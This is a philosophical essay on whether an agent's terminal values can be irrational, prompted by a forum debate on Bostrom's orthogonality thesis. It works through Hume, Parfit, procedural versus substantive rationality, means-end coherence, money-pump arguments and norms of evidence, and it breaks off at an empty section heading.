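# Can terminal values be irrational? Instrumental rationality and the wider rationality of an advanced AI

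## The three questions and the terms they use

An agent is instrumentally rational when it chooses suitable means to its ends, whatever those ends are. Almost every account of practical reason includes this ability, but philosophers disagree about whether rational action requires anything more. Some think that a person's ultimate ends cannot be rationally criticized, a view they usually trace to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Others think that certain ends are irrational to have, however cleverly the person pursues them. People who study AI have taken up the dispute because they want to know whether a very capable system would come to have sensible goals simply by being capable.

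On 5 April 2023 a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog posted *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* on an online forum. The thesis, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. The blogger used Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and he expected a very intelligent AI to abandon any goal that arbitrary. In the comments the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell distinguished procedural rationality, which covers things like weighing evidence and avoiding incoherence, from substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to the reasons there are. He wrote that indifference to Tuesdays might be procedurally rational and still be "objectively crazy". The blogger replied that procedural rationality seemed to him roughly the same as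 instrumental rationality, and that he would expect an AI to be rational in general. Another commenter, Marcel D, saw nothing irrational in a utility function on which no experience matters on a Tuesday, if that is someone's terminal value.

The exchange contains three questions:

- Do the procedural norms of reasoning reduce to instrumental rationality, so that weighing evidence and avoiding contradiction are only ways of getting what one wants?
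- Can a terminal value, something an agent values for its own sake, be irrational?
- Would an advanced AI be rational in any sense wider than the instrumental one?

The question about terminal values is the most general of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* lists it among the main issues in its field, as the question of whether the norms for assessing action help us to criticise our ends or only our means. Answering it does not settle the question about AI. A commenter in the same thread, yefreitor, agreed with Parfit that the man with the Tuesday attitude is manifestly irrational, but added that this has little to do with what preferences a sufficiently intelligent agent can have. Some of the disagreement in the thread is also about words, since people used "rational" in different senses.

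### Terminal and instrumental values

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) explains the difference between means and ends with the example of Joan, whose sister has pneumonia. Joan wants to give her sister penicillin, and she wants her sister to live. If Joan came to believe that penicillin would kill her sister, she would fight to keep it away from her, but she would want her sister to recover just as much as before. Penicillin therefore has instrumental value for Joan, because she wants it only for what she expects it to bring about. Her sister's life has terminal value for her, because she wants it for its own sake. Authors who write about AI often call a terminal value a "final goal".

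Yudkowsky pointed out a flaw in this first definition. If saving her sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, Joan would withhold the penicillin, though it would grieve her. Her wish therefore seems to depend on consequences after all. He fixed the definition by assigning value to whole outcomes. Joan can then count her sister's recovery in favour of both an outcome where the Earth survives and one where it doesn't, and still rate the second far below the first.

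Instrumental values matter only as means to something else. A man who wants chocolate wants to drive to the supermarket, and so he wants to get into his car. He does not tear the door off with a steam shovel, because he wants to get in only so that he can drive away. Each instrumental value depends on a belief about what leads to what, so critics can remove the value by showing that the belief is false. They cannot do this with terminal values, or at least not in any obvious way.

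### Expected utility

A utility function is an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents what an agent prefers, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Decision theorists combine it with probabilities to rank actions. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *a*, and U(*o*) is the outcome's utility. The agent multiplies how good each outcome is by how likely the action makes it, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total.

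In Yudkowsky's example, Joan's sister has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. Joan assigns a utility of 1 to her sister living and 0 to her sister dying. Giving the drug then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so Joan gives the drug.

Joan has a brother, Ned, who shares all her beliefs about penicillin but wants her dead. He wants this for its own sake, not for an inheritance or because of an old grudge. He assigns 1 to her dying and 0 to her living.

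| Action | Chance that the sister lives | Expected utility for Joan | Expected utility for Ned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give penicillin | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Withhold penicillin | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Ned withholds the drug, and his arithmetic is as good as Joan's. The utilities are inputs to the calculation, and no step in it checks them. Wolfgang Schwarz states explicitly in his course notes, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, that using the word "utility" for whatever an agent wants does not mean endorsing those wants. He imagines a person whose abusive partner has manipulated her into doing degrading things to please him. Her choices may fit her desires perfectly. Schwarz suggests that if something is wrong with what she does, the fault lies in her desires, and that a theory defining utility as her welfare would wrongly place the fault in how she chooses.

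Marcel D was right that someone can write down a utility function that ignores Tuesdays, and that an agent could maximise it without error. But the formula doesn't help us decide whether the agent is rational to have those preferences.

Utility in this sense is also different from pleasure. Schwarz notes that the founders of utilitarianism, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, did not properly distinguish the two, and that people still conflate them. Joan's utility function ranks outcomes by whether her sister lives, and need not depend on Joan's own feelings. Similarly, an agent can assign no utility to avoiding pain on a Tuesday, even if it feels that pain as sharply as on any other day.

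Some utilities do depend on beliefs, which can make it hard for an observer to tell what an agent values terminally. Schwarz describes someone with two basic desires, to be free of pain and to be admired. She assigns 5 to being admired and free of pain, 1 to being admired and in pain, 0 to having neither pain nor admiration, and −5 to being in pain and unadmired. Under a rule that Richard Jeffrey discovered in the 1960s, the utility of being in pain is the average utility of the ways it could turn out, weighted by how likely she thinks each is if she is in pain. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that people will admire her if she is in pain and 5 per cent confident that they will if she is not. Being in pain then has a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, and being free of pain has a utility of 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.25, so she prefers being in pain. An observer might think she has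 a strange terminal value, but she dislikes pain as much as anyone and prefers it here because of an unusual belief about when people will admire her.

Jeffrey's rule determines derived utilities like these from an agent's beliefs and basic utilities. It does not constrain the basic utilities, which are the numbers an agent gives to outcomes that settle everything she cares about. Schwarz says that every possible set of degrees of belief is compatible with every possible set of basic utilities. This applies to the formal model, and he leaves it to his students to argue whether rationality constrains basic desires in some further way.

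### Reasons, and three kinds of rationality

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an attitude or an act. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, admitted that this is barely a definition, since "counts in favour of" just means "is a reason for". He thought the concept was too basic to explain in other terms. Examples explain it better than a definition does. For instance, the fact that penicillin cures pneumonia is a reason for Joan to give it to her sister.

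Parfit also separated what people have reason to do from what it is rational for them to do. Reasons come from the facts, while rationality depends on what the person believes. If someone falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, though he has no reason to jump. If the pharmacist has put the wrong drug in the bottle and Joan doesn't know, she has a strong reason to leave it shut, but she is still perfectly rational to open it. Parfit thought that the two coincide when people know the relevant facts.

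The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives a fairly exact condition for failures of instrumental rationality. Someone is instrumentally incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. Joan would be instrumentally incoherent if she intended to save her sister, believed that she would do so only if she intended to give the penicillin, and did not intend to give it. The condition depends on what Joan believes, so it makes no difference whether the bottle is mislabelled.

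This is one example of a coherence requirement, a norm on how an agent's beliefs, preferences and intentions must fit together. Other coherence requirements do not mention means and ends. If Joan believes both that her sister is allergic to penicillin and that her sister is not, her beliefs are incoherent whatever she is trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) notes that people can recognise such a clash without agreeing about which attitude is mistaken, and without knowing anything about the person's circumstances.

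*Procedural rationality* is reasoning well in any way we can describe without saying which ends are good. It includes the coherence requirements and others, such as handling evidence well. Suppose Joan reads three careful trials in which penicillin worked, then hears one story from a neighbour in which it failed, and goes by the story because she heard it last. A critic can point out her error without judging whether her sister's life is worth saving, and could point out the same error in Ned.

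*Substantive rationality* is responding correctly to the reasons there are, including reasons to have some ends and not others. Ned may satisfy every procedural norm by weighing the trials properly, keeping his beliefs consistent, and taking the means to his end. But he has still failed to respond to reasons that apply to him if his sister's life is worth protecting regardless of what he wants and if her death is worth nothing as an end.

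Writers draw these lines in different places. The encyclopedia's "structural" rationality is narrower than Chappell's "procedural" rationality because it covers only coherence. The encyclopedia counts believing in astrology against the evidence as a substantive failure, whereas Chappell would treat the weighing of evidence as procedural. The economist Herbert Simon, quoted in Thorstad's *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn* (2022), used "substantive" for the extent to which people choose appropriate actions and "procedural" for how effective their methods of choosing are, given the limits of human minds.

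Some philosophers, including John Broome, go further and deny that substantive rationality is a kind of rationality at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one of their arguments. Lois doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, yet nobody would call her irrational for eating it. On this view, rationality depends only on what is in the agent's mind, while reasons can change even if the mind stays the same. Defenders of substantive rationality reply that rationality only requires people to respond to the reasons their evidence makes available.

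The fish argument is weaker than it may seem when applied to terminal values. Lois is excused because she is ignorant, but Ned knows all the relevant facts, including what death is and what his sister would lose. A philosopher who still declines to call him irrational can agree that he has decisive reason to give up his end, which leaves only a dispute about whether to use the word "irrational".

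The dispute over where reasons come from is about more than labels. Subjectivists about reasons hold that all reasons for acting come from the agent's own desires or aims, perhaps the ones the agent would have after better information and reflection. Objectivists hold that some reasons come from facts about what is worth wanting, whatever the agent desires. Parfit, an objectivist, observed that the two camps often agree about what to do, since most of what people want is in some way worth having. He thought they disagree most deeply about reasons for having desires in the first place. On his view, Joan has a reason to want her sister to live, and that same reason is her reason for giving the penicillin. Many subjectivists would say that her reason for giving it comes from her wanting her sister to live, and that if she did not want this, her reasoning need not be at fault.

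### Hume's position

The classic argument that we cannot assess terminal values by reason comes from David Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume uses "passion" to mean whatever moves a person, including both desires and emotions.

Hume divided reasoning into two kinds. The first concerns abstract relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and affects action only when it serves a practical purpose, as when a merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay his debt. The second traces causes and effects, but learning that one thing causes another doesn't move people to act if they care about neither. Hume concluded that reason alone never produces an action. He inferred that it cannot resist a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could do that and reason has none of its own. This led to his best-known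 line on the subject, that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also argues that a passion cannot be contrary to reason, because it doesn't represent anything. In his view, something is contrary to reason only when it misrepresents how things are, as a false belief does. A man's anger cannot be false, he argues, because it no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does.

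Hume allowed two cases in which people may call a passion unreasonable:

- The passion rests on a false belief about its object, as when someone fears a thing that does not exist. Hume might long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and once a friend convinces him that it is not, the longing stops.
- The person acts on the passion by means that are insufficient for the end, having misjudged what causes what.

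He added that even here, strictly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. When a passion involves neither mistake, the understanding can neither justify nor condemn it. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest unease. The same is true of preferring what one admits is one's own lesser good to one's greater. This last example is the closest to the man who would take a worse pain because it falls on a Tuesday. Ned is not unreasonable on this view either, because his beliefs are accurate and his methods work.

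Hume explained why so many people think otherwise. Calm passions, such as benevolence, love of life and a general attachment to what is good, guide conduct while producing little feeling. Reasoning also produces little feeling, so people mistake these passions for reason. When someone resists a temptation for the sake of her future, she may credit reason, but on Hume's view she resisted because a calm passion was stronger than a violent one.

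Later writers call "Humean" the view that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality, though it is doubtful that Hume held it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways in which his account differs from instrumental rationality. In an example of Broome's, a man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false belief, so he is not open to criticism on Hume's account, although his seems a pure case of instrumental irrationality. Conversely, a driver who wants to reach Memphis and takes the wrong road, sincerely believing it is the right one, is open to criticism on Hume's account because his belief is false, even though his attitudes fit together perfectly. Many philosophers have concluded that Hume was a sceptic about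 all practical reason, including instrumental reason, though this reading has its critics.

Hume's conclusion depends on equating "contrary to reason" with "false", and the man on the windowsill may be a counterexample to that equation. If the man is irrational, then something other than a false belief can make a person irrational, and the fact that passions are neither true nor false no longer shows that they can't be irrational. But this doesn't show that a terminal value can be irrational. The man's problem is that his attitudes conflict with each other, and a terminal value need not conflict with anything else in the agent who has it.

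### Irrational, immoral or merely odd

People who object to someone's terminal values may be making any of three complaints, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

To call a value *immoral* is to say that it is wrong to have it or act on it, usually because of what it means for others. Hume's man who would let the world end to save his finger is immoral, even if Hume is right that reason does not condemn him. Immanuel Kant, on the other side of the debate, made a similar separation with the example of a doctor who means to cure his patient and a poisoner who means to kill his victim. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, if each fails to intend the means he believes necessary, they are incoherent in exactly the same way, and the poisoner's wickedness does not make him more incoherent. Kant also thought that reason requires people to obey the moral law, so for him the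 poisoner had a further rational fault, but that claim needs an argument beyond the meaning of "irrational".

A value is *odd* if few people share it or its appeal is hard to see. Someone whose only basic desire was for a certain stranger on another continent to be happy would be very odd. She would not be immoral, and on Hume's view or a subjectivist's she need not be irrational. People can also be irrational in entirely normal ways. Many intend to see a dentist and know that they must call to make an appointment, but go months without even intending to call.

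"Irrational" is also used more loosely for anything that goes against a person's own interests. In this sense Joan is irrational if she spends her savings on her sister's treatment, but calling her so means only that she cares about somebody else. Schwarz sets this use aside as a different topic.

The example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is useful because it helps separate the complaints that an attitude is immoral, odd or mistaken. His attitude concerns only his own pain, so there is little basis for calling it immoral, and no one denies that he is odd. Whether he is also making a mistake remains open.

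## Whether procedural rationality is only instrumental rationality

The blogger who started the forum thread thought that procedural rationality "just seems roughly like instrumental rationality". If he is right, weighing evidence and keeping one's beliefs consistent are only ways of pursuing ends well, and an agent that did both perfectly would just be very good at getting what it wanted. Otherwise, some norms of reasoning apply to agents whatever they want, which makes it easier to believe that norms about ends could too. The answer depends partly on what he meant by "procedural", which has two established senses.

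### Simon's sense and Parfit's

Herbert Simon wanted to explain why economists and psychologists meant such different things by "rational". In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), he called behaviour substantively rational when it suits the agent's given goals within the limits of the situation. For example, someone who wants the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional standards, and knows the price and composition of each food, faces a problem with one right answer. He called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Studying procedural rationality in the diet problem means looking at how the person finds the answer and how much computing it takes.

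The two can differ when the best answer is too hard to find. A travelling salesman who must visit 20 cities and return home can choose among about 60 million billion round trips. He can't check them all, so a theory on which he should simply take the shortest trip is little use to him. He needs a method that finds a fairly short trip in reasonable time. Simon found the same thing in studies of chess, where expert players seldom consider as many as 100 continuations before moving. They recognise familiar patterns of pieces, look a little way down a few promising lines, and stop when they find a move that is good enough.

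Simon's "substantive rationality" takes the goals as given, whether or not they are worth having, so it is close to what philosophers call instrumental rationality. His "procedural rationality" is also instrumental, more or less by definition. For example, a method for choosing chess moves is good because it wins games without taking too much time and effort. If the blogger had Simon's sense in mind, his remark was roughly correct.

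Chappell was using the word in a sense closer to Parfit's. In his later book *On What Matters*, Parfit described procedurally rational deliberation as fully imaginative, free of wishful thinking and correct in its estimates of probability. Norms of this kind, which take no side on which ends are good, usually include the following:

- **Evidence-based belief:** believing what the evidence supports, whether or not one would like it to be true.
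- **Consistent belief:** not believing both a claim and its denial.
- **Consistent preference:** for example, not preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.
- **Means-end coherence:** intending the means that one believes one's ends require.
- **Full information:** knowing the facts that bear on the choice.
- **Vivid imagination:** picturing in some detail what each option would be like.

Full information and vivid imagination are ideals more than requirements, because nobody is irrational for lacking a fact she had no way of knowing.

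Nothing on this list depends on limited computing power. Simon observed that an omniscient being would not need to consider computational efficiency, since it would see every consequence of its premises at once. It would not need Simon's procedural norms, but it would still be irrational in Parfit's sense if it had cyclic preferences. A busy chess player might be procedurally rational in using an excellent rule of thumb, while holding a few inconsistent beliefs about the position.

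### What means-end coherence requires

Philosophers have had to word the instrumental norm carefully because, under simpler versions, people who have done nothing wrong would count as incoherent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's full wording, a person is incoherent if she believes that she will achieve her end only if she intends the means now, and yet does not intend them. The means has to be one she believes necessary, since someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get her there can sensibly refuse to fly if she plans to take a ship. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may believe that she must cause pain to do it. She need not intend the pain, because she will pull the tooth whether or not she intends to hurt anyone, but she does have to intend to use her instruments. A new doctoral student who knows that she must eventually submit some final paperwork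 isn't incoherent if she has formed no intention about it yet, since she can trust herself to form one when the time comes. The philosopher Joseph Raz concluded that people may have very few opportunities to be instrumentally incoherent in the strict sense.

There is also a dispute about where the word "required" belongs. Write I(E) for "she intends to do E" and B for "she believes that she will do E only if she now intends to do M". The two candidates are:

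- **Narrow scope:** if I(E) and B, then she is required to have I(M).
- **Wide scope:** she is required to make it the case that, if I(E) and B, then I(M).

On the narrow version, once she has the end and the belief, she can comply only by intending the means. On the wide version, she can also comply by dropping the end or the belief.

Joan's brother Ned intends that she die, and we can suppose he believes he will bring this about only if he intends to withhold the penicillin. The narrow version then requires him to intend to withhold it. If being required to do something means that one ought to do it, Ned ought to intend to withhold the drug simply because he intends his sister's death, which is hard to accept. John Broome and others avoid this result by adopting the wide version, which requires only that Ned not hold this aim and this belief while failing to intend the means. He can meet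 that requirement by giving up his aim.

The wide version also has an awkward consequence. Suppose Joan intends to save her sister, has excellent evidence that only penicillin will work, and does not intend to give her any. Joan could comply with the wide version by persuading herself that penicillin is unnecessary. Her attitudes would then fit together, but she would have ignored her evidence. A critic needs a different procedural norm to explain what is wrong with that.

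### One norm among several

A person can satisfy means-end coherence and still violate other procedural norms. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) lists several coherence requirements separately, including one against intending two things that one believes one cannot both do. Take a man who intends to be in both Paris and Rome at noon on Friday, and who knows that this is impossible. If he buys a ticket to each city and intends all the other means that each trip requires, he is means-end coherent, but he is still irrational because he knows he can't carry out both intentions.

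Instrumental rationality is therefore part of procedural rationality. This is much weaker than claiming that procedural rationality is only instrumental rationality. The blogger's post calls instrumental rationality "just a subset of general rationality", which alone is no reason to equate it with procedural rationality. To defend the stronger claim, someone would have to show that the other procedural norms are instrumental too, most naturally by arguing that agents should follow them because doing so helps agents get what they want.

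Some philosophers have tried the opposite reduction, deriving means-end coherence from norms on belief. Gilbert Harman and J. David Velleman, among others, hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. On this view, if Joan intends to save her sister, she believes that she will. She also believes that she will do so only if she intends to give the penicillin. Together these beliefs imply that she intends to give it. If she has no such intention, then either she has failed to draw an obvious conclusion, or she has drawn it and is wrong about her own mind. Either way, the fault would lie in her beliefs.

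There are good objections to this. Michael Bratman imagines a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but doesn't believe he will, because he knows he tends to go onto autopilot once he is riding. He can still be means-end incoherent without that belief. It is also unclear why being wrong about one's own intentions should count as irrational, since people can usually hold a false belief without being incoherent.

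Or perhaps neither norm comes from the other. According to *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, a set of attitudes is coherent if there is a logically possible world where the person has exactly those attitudes and all of them are satisfied, with the beliefs true and the intentions carried out. There is no such world for someone who believes both a claim and its denial, for the man bound for Paris and Rome, or for the incoherent Joan. In any world where Joan saves her sister and her belief about the means is true, she intends to give the penicillin, but the incoherent Joan doesn't intend this. If this account is correct, means-end incoherence is one example of a more general fault.

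The reduction also runs into a regress, which philosophers have adapted from a puzzle Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Imagine a man who has an end, sees the necessary means, and does nothing. A friend suggests that he adopt a further end, being instrumentally rational. This won't help, because he will fail to take the means to the new end just as he did with the old one. Peter Railton concluded that the commitment to instrumental rationality can't be just one more end that an agent happens to have. A sceptic can reply that instrumental rationality is a capacity she exercises, and can still ask why she should exercise it. But an instrumentalist who accepts Railton's conclusion is committed to at least one norm whose force doesn't come from serving an end, so it would be odd for him to reject other norms merely because they don't serve one.

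### Consistent preferences and the money pump

Instrumentalists have worked out their case in most detail for preferences. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated four axioms about preferences between gambles, where a gamble gives each of several outcomes some probability:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
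- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then there is some mixture of A and C that it likes exactly as much as B.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A, and otherwise C, to a gamble with the same chance of B, and otherwise C.

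Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences obey all four axioms, there is a utility function on which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Joan and Ned can both obey the axioms, because no axiom concerns what the outcomes are.

Instrumentalists usually argue that people should obey them because those who don't can be made to lose by their own standards. Suppose Ruth has cyclic preferences among three paintings. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time strongly enough to pay £10 to swap for the one she prefers. She also prefers more money to less. She owns A and has £100 when a dealer arrives.

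1. The dealer offers C in exchange for A and £10. Ruth prefers C, so she accepts. She now has C and £90.
2. He offers B in exchange for C and £10. She accepts, and has B and £80.
3. He offers A in exchange for B and £10. She accepts, and has A and £70.

Ruth has the painting she started with and £30 less. If the dealer takes her round twice more, she will have A and £10.

One reply is that Ruth could foresee the loss and avoid it while keeping her cyclic preferences. Suppose she knows that the dealer will make these three offers in this order, and that he will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can work backwards from the last offer. If she ever holds B and £80, she will trade it for A and £70. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and £70, and she would rather keep C and £90, so she will refuse it. This means that accepting the first offer leaves her with C and £90.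 She prefers that to A and £100, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second.

The dealer can avoid this problem by asking for his money at the start. Johan Gustafsson uses a pump of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends the axioms of expected utility theory against the standard objections. Suppose again that Ruth has A and £100 and knows the whole plan. The dealer will leave as soon as she accepts an offer.

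| Offer | If Ruth accepts | If Ruth declines | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay £10 to end the dealings now | A and £90 | She gets offer 2 | Accepts, since she prefers A and £90 to the B and £100 she would otherwise end up with |
| 2. Swap A for B, free | B and £100 | She gets offer 3 | Would accept, since she prefers B to the C she would otherwise end up with |
| 3. Swap A for C, free | C and £100 | A and £100 | Would accept, since she prefers C to A |

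Ruth pays £10 to keep a painting she already owns. She could have had A and £100 by refusing every offer. This time foresight causes the loss, because she pays to stop herself from making choices she knows she would make later.

She could still refuse every offer. At the third offer she would prefer C to A, but if she turned it down anyway, and knew in advance that she would, she would have no need to pay. Defenders of the money pump object that she would then be choosing an option she likes less, and they take it as obvious that an instrumentally rational agent doesn't do that.

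Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, disputes this assumption. She argues that defenders of the money pump use two different standards for judging whether an agent has done well. Officially, they use the agent's preferences between whole outcomes, such as "A and £90". Thoma argues that the money pump fails by that standard, and that it persuades people because they rely on the agent's more basic desires for simpler things. Ruth, for example, wants money and has handed some over for nothing.

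Once we judge Ruth's choices by her basic desires, though, it is no longer obvious that she must always choose the outcome she prefers. Preferences between outcomes can misrepresent what an agent basically wants. Someone who wants to stay sober may, for ten minutes on a Friday evening, prefer to have a drink, and she gets more of what she basically wants if she doesn't act on that preference. Ruth's basic desires might also permit more than one ranking of the paintings. If so, she could go against her ranking when a dealer is about to exploit her, or switch to another permitted ranking for the afternoon, and keep her cyclic preferences the rest of the time.

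Thoma thinks the best case for the axioms treats preferences as dispositions to choose. Some people want their dispositions to be stable over time and from one situation to another. If Ruth does, she has an instrumental reason to give up the cycle, because refusing some trades and temporarily changing her ranking would frustrate that desire. If she doesn't, instrumental rationality permits her more than orthodox decision theory does.

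Thoma extends the argument to choices under uncertainty, where the best-known difficulty is a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In one common version, people first choose between £1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of £1 million and a 10 per cent chance of £5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the £5 million gamble in the second. This violates independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million removed from both, and removing the same thing from both should not change which option a person prefers. Decision theorists have argued against these preferences by describing sequences of choices in which people who hold them are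 sure to lose. Thoma replies that these arguments fail for much the same reasons as the money pump, and that they too apply only to agents who want to be steady.

The dispute between Gustafsson and Thoma depends on whether an agent must choose what she prefers at each step. If she must, Gustafsson's money pump works against Ruth. If not, the instrumentalist can either accept that cyclic preferences are sometimes rational or still call them irrational for some reason other than that they leave the agent worse off. Accepting that they are sometimes rational seems more consistent for an instrumentalist, but then the norm of consistent preference doesn't apply to everyone.

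Even a successful money pump would show only that Ruth should get rid of the cycle, and any of the six ways to rank three paintings without ties would do that. A man could likewise rank all his possible futures without a cycle and give Tuesday's pain no weight, though whether a dealer could profit from him also depends on how his preferences change as Tuesday approaches.

### Beliefs and evidence

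Instrumentalists similarly hold that people should believe what the evidence supports because doing so is a means to something they want, usually having true beliefs or acting successfully. This explains many cases. Simon describes experiments in which people saw a random sequence of symbols, 70 per cent X and 30 per cent O, and earned rewards for predicting the next one. Predicting X every time would have been right 70 per cent of the time. Almost everyone looked for a pattern instead and guessed X about as often as it appeared, so they were right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The only exceptions Simon knew of were some expert game theorists. The others reasoned badly about the sequence and so missed out on rewards they wanted.

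An instrumentalist can also explain why comforting beliefs are dangerous. People use the same beliefs in many decisions, so a false belief that helps with one can do damage in another. Suppose Joan would be a more cheerful nurse if she thought her sister's chance of living without penicillin was 0.7 instead of 0.3. She would then think the drug added only 0.2 to her sister's chances, when it really adds 0.6, and she might decide that it wasn't worth its price.

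Thomas Kelly's critique, *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003), focuses on beliefs the agent has no use for. There are many subjects on which people don't care what the truth is, and some truths they would rather not learn. Someone about to see a film may not want to know how it ends. If a friend tells her anyway, she has strong evidence about the ending, and so a strong reason to believe him, even though the belief serves none of her goals and spoils her evening. A person beside her who did want to know would have the same evidence and just as much reason to believe it, so the reason doesn't seem to depend on what either of them wants.

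Instrumentalists might reply that everyone has a standing goal of believing the truth about everything. But this looks like something they invented to save the theory, and in this case the filmgoer wanted the opposite. Or they might say that any truth could turn out to be useful. That is sometimes so, but she would still have reason to believe the friend even if she were certain the information would never help her.

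A better reply is that people can't easily decide topic by topic whether to respond to evidence, and someone who generally follows it will do better at almost anything she attempts. So the filmgoer has good instrumental reason to make a habit of believing credible testimony, even if it occasionally ruins a film. But a reason to have a habit need not be a reason to act on it every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for attempts to explain why people should be means-end coherent, and it applies here too. The reply explains why the habit is good for her, but Kelly claimed that she has a reason to believe this particular thing.

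Instrumentalists can also accept the result and deny that she has any reason to believe her friend, except that the belief would be correct by the standards people use to judge beliefs. On this view, a well-supported belief is like a legal move in chess, which matters only to someone who wants to play. This is consistent, but it gives up the attempt to derive the standards from her goals. It leaves standards that she can violate and that her goals don't explain.

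The instrumentalist has a stronger position on inquiry, which covers what to investigate and for how long. Hooker (2022), in *Rationality, reasons, and rules*, imagines someone sitting in an ivory tower drawing valid inferences while the city burns around her. Her logic may be perfect, but drawing inferences takes time and effort, and she should be doing something else. What a person should investigate plainly depends on what matters to her, or simply on what matters. Thorstad relates Simon's interest in procedures to a recent shift among philosophers of knowledge from norms on belief to norms on inquiry. Instrumentalism seems plausible for much of inquiry. Kelly's objection, however, concerns what to believe once the evidence has arrived, and his argument there looks stronger than the replies.

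Hooker also suggests unifying the norms in a different way, by saying that avoiding inconsistency and drawing inferences could count as ways of responding to reasons, since people have conclusive reason not to believe both of two inconsistent claims. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, report that the idea of rationality as responding to reasons was dominant for a time in the late twentieth century, then came under sustained attack, and has recently revived. This idea easily explains the filmgoer's case, because her evidence gives her a reason that she would be ignoring.

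### Deliberation that could change an end

Full information and vivid imagination cause a different problem for the reduction. In his 2001 paper, Parfit distinguished two kinds of subjectivist theory. According to theories of *instrumental* rationality, a person has a reason to do something if it might help fulfil one of her present desires. According to theories of *deliberative* rationality, she has a reason to do it if she would be motivated to do it after learning the relevant facts and deliberating in some way.

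These theories can give opposite answers because deliberation may change what a person wants. A commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* suggested that people who became better at imagining life as a slave would be less likely to support slavery. Similarly, if Ned spent an hour vividly picturing his sister's last days, he might stop wanting her to die. On the deliberative theory, he might then have a reason to give her the penicillin, but on the instrumental theory he has none, because he presently wants her to die.

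He also has no instrumental reason to go through the exercise. It would serve his present end only by accident, and if he suspected it would weaken his resolve, he would have a reason to avoid it. Imagining things vividly often helps people get what they already want, for instance by making them realize they wouldn't enjoy a job. But when a person's ends are themselves in question, those ends may not give them a reason to imagine things vividly.

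### Whether a successful reduction would protect terminal values

The reduction works best for methods of choosing and inquiring under limited time, where the blogger's remark sounds most natural. It partly works for consistent preferences, though apparently only for agents who care about being steady. It works poorly for evidence and vivid imagination. If someone solved all these problems and showed that every procedural norm is a means to the agent's ends, it would be natural to conclude that terminal values can't be irrational.

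That conclusion follows only if procedural rationality is all the rationality there is. An objectivist such as Parfit would reject that premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that he can do it by pressing a button. If he intends to press it, his attitudes are perfectly coherent. On an objectivist theory, he still ought not to intend it, because his aim is not worth achieving. This criticism applies whether or not the norms of coherence reduce to instrumental rationality.

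An objectivist can even agree that every reason for action is instrumental. She might say that people have reason to do something only if it helps to bring about a valuable state of affairs. She could still criticise the madman for aiming at something with no value. So "all reasons are instrumental" doesn't imply "all ends are equally rational" unless it means that the reasons come from whatever the agent happens to desire.

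If procedural rationality doesn't reduce to instrumental rationality, that wouldn't count against Ned's terminal value either, since he may satisfy all the procedural norms whether or not they depend on his ends. Calling the end itself irrational requires a norm that applies to ends, unless, as Broome has argued, the norm of consistent preference already depends on judgements about what it is rational to care about.

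## What an agent indifferent to Tuesdays would be like

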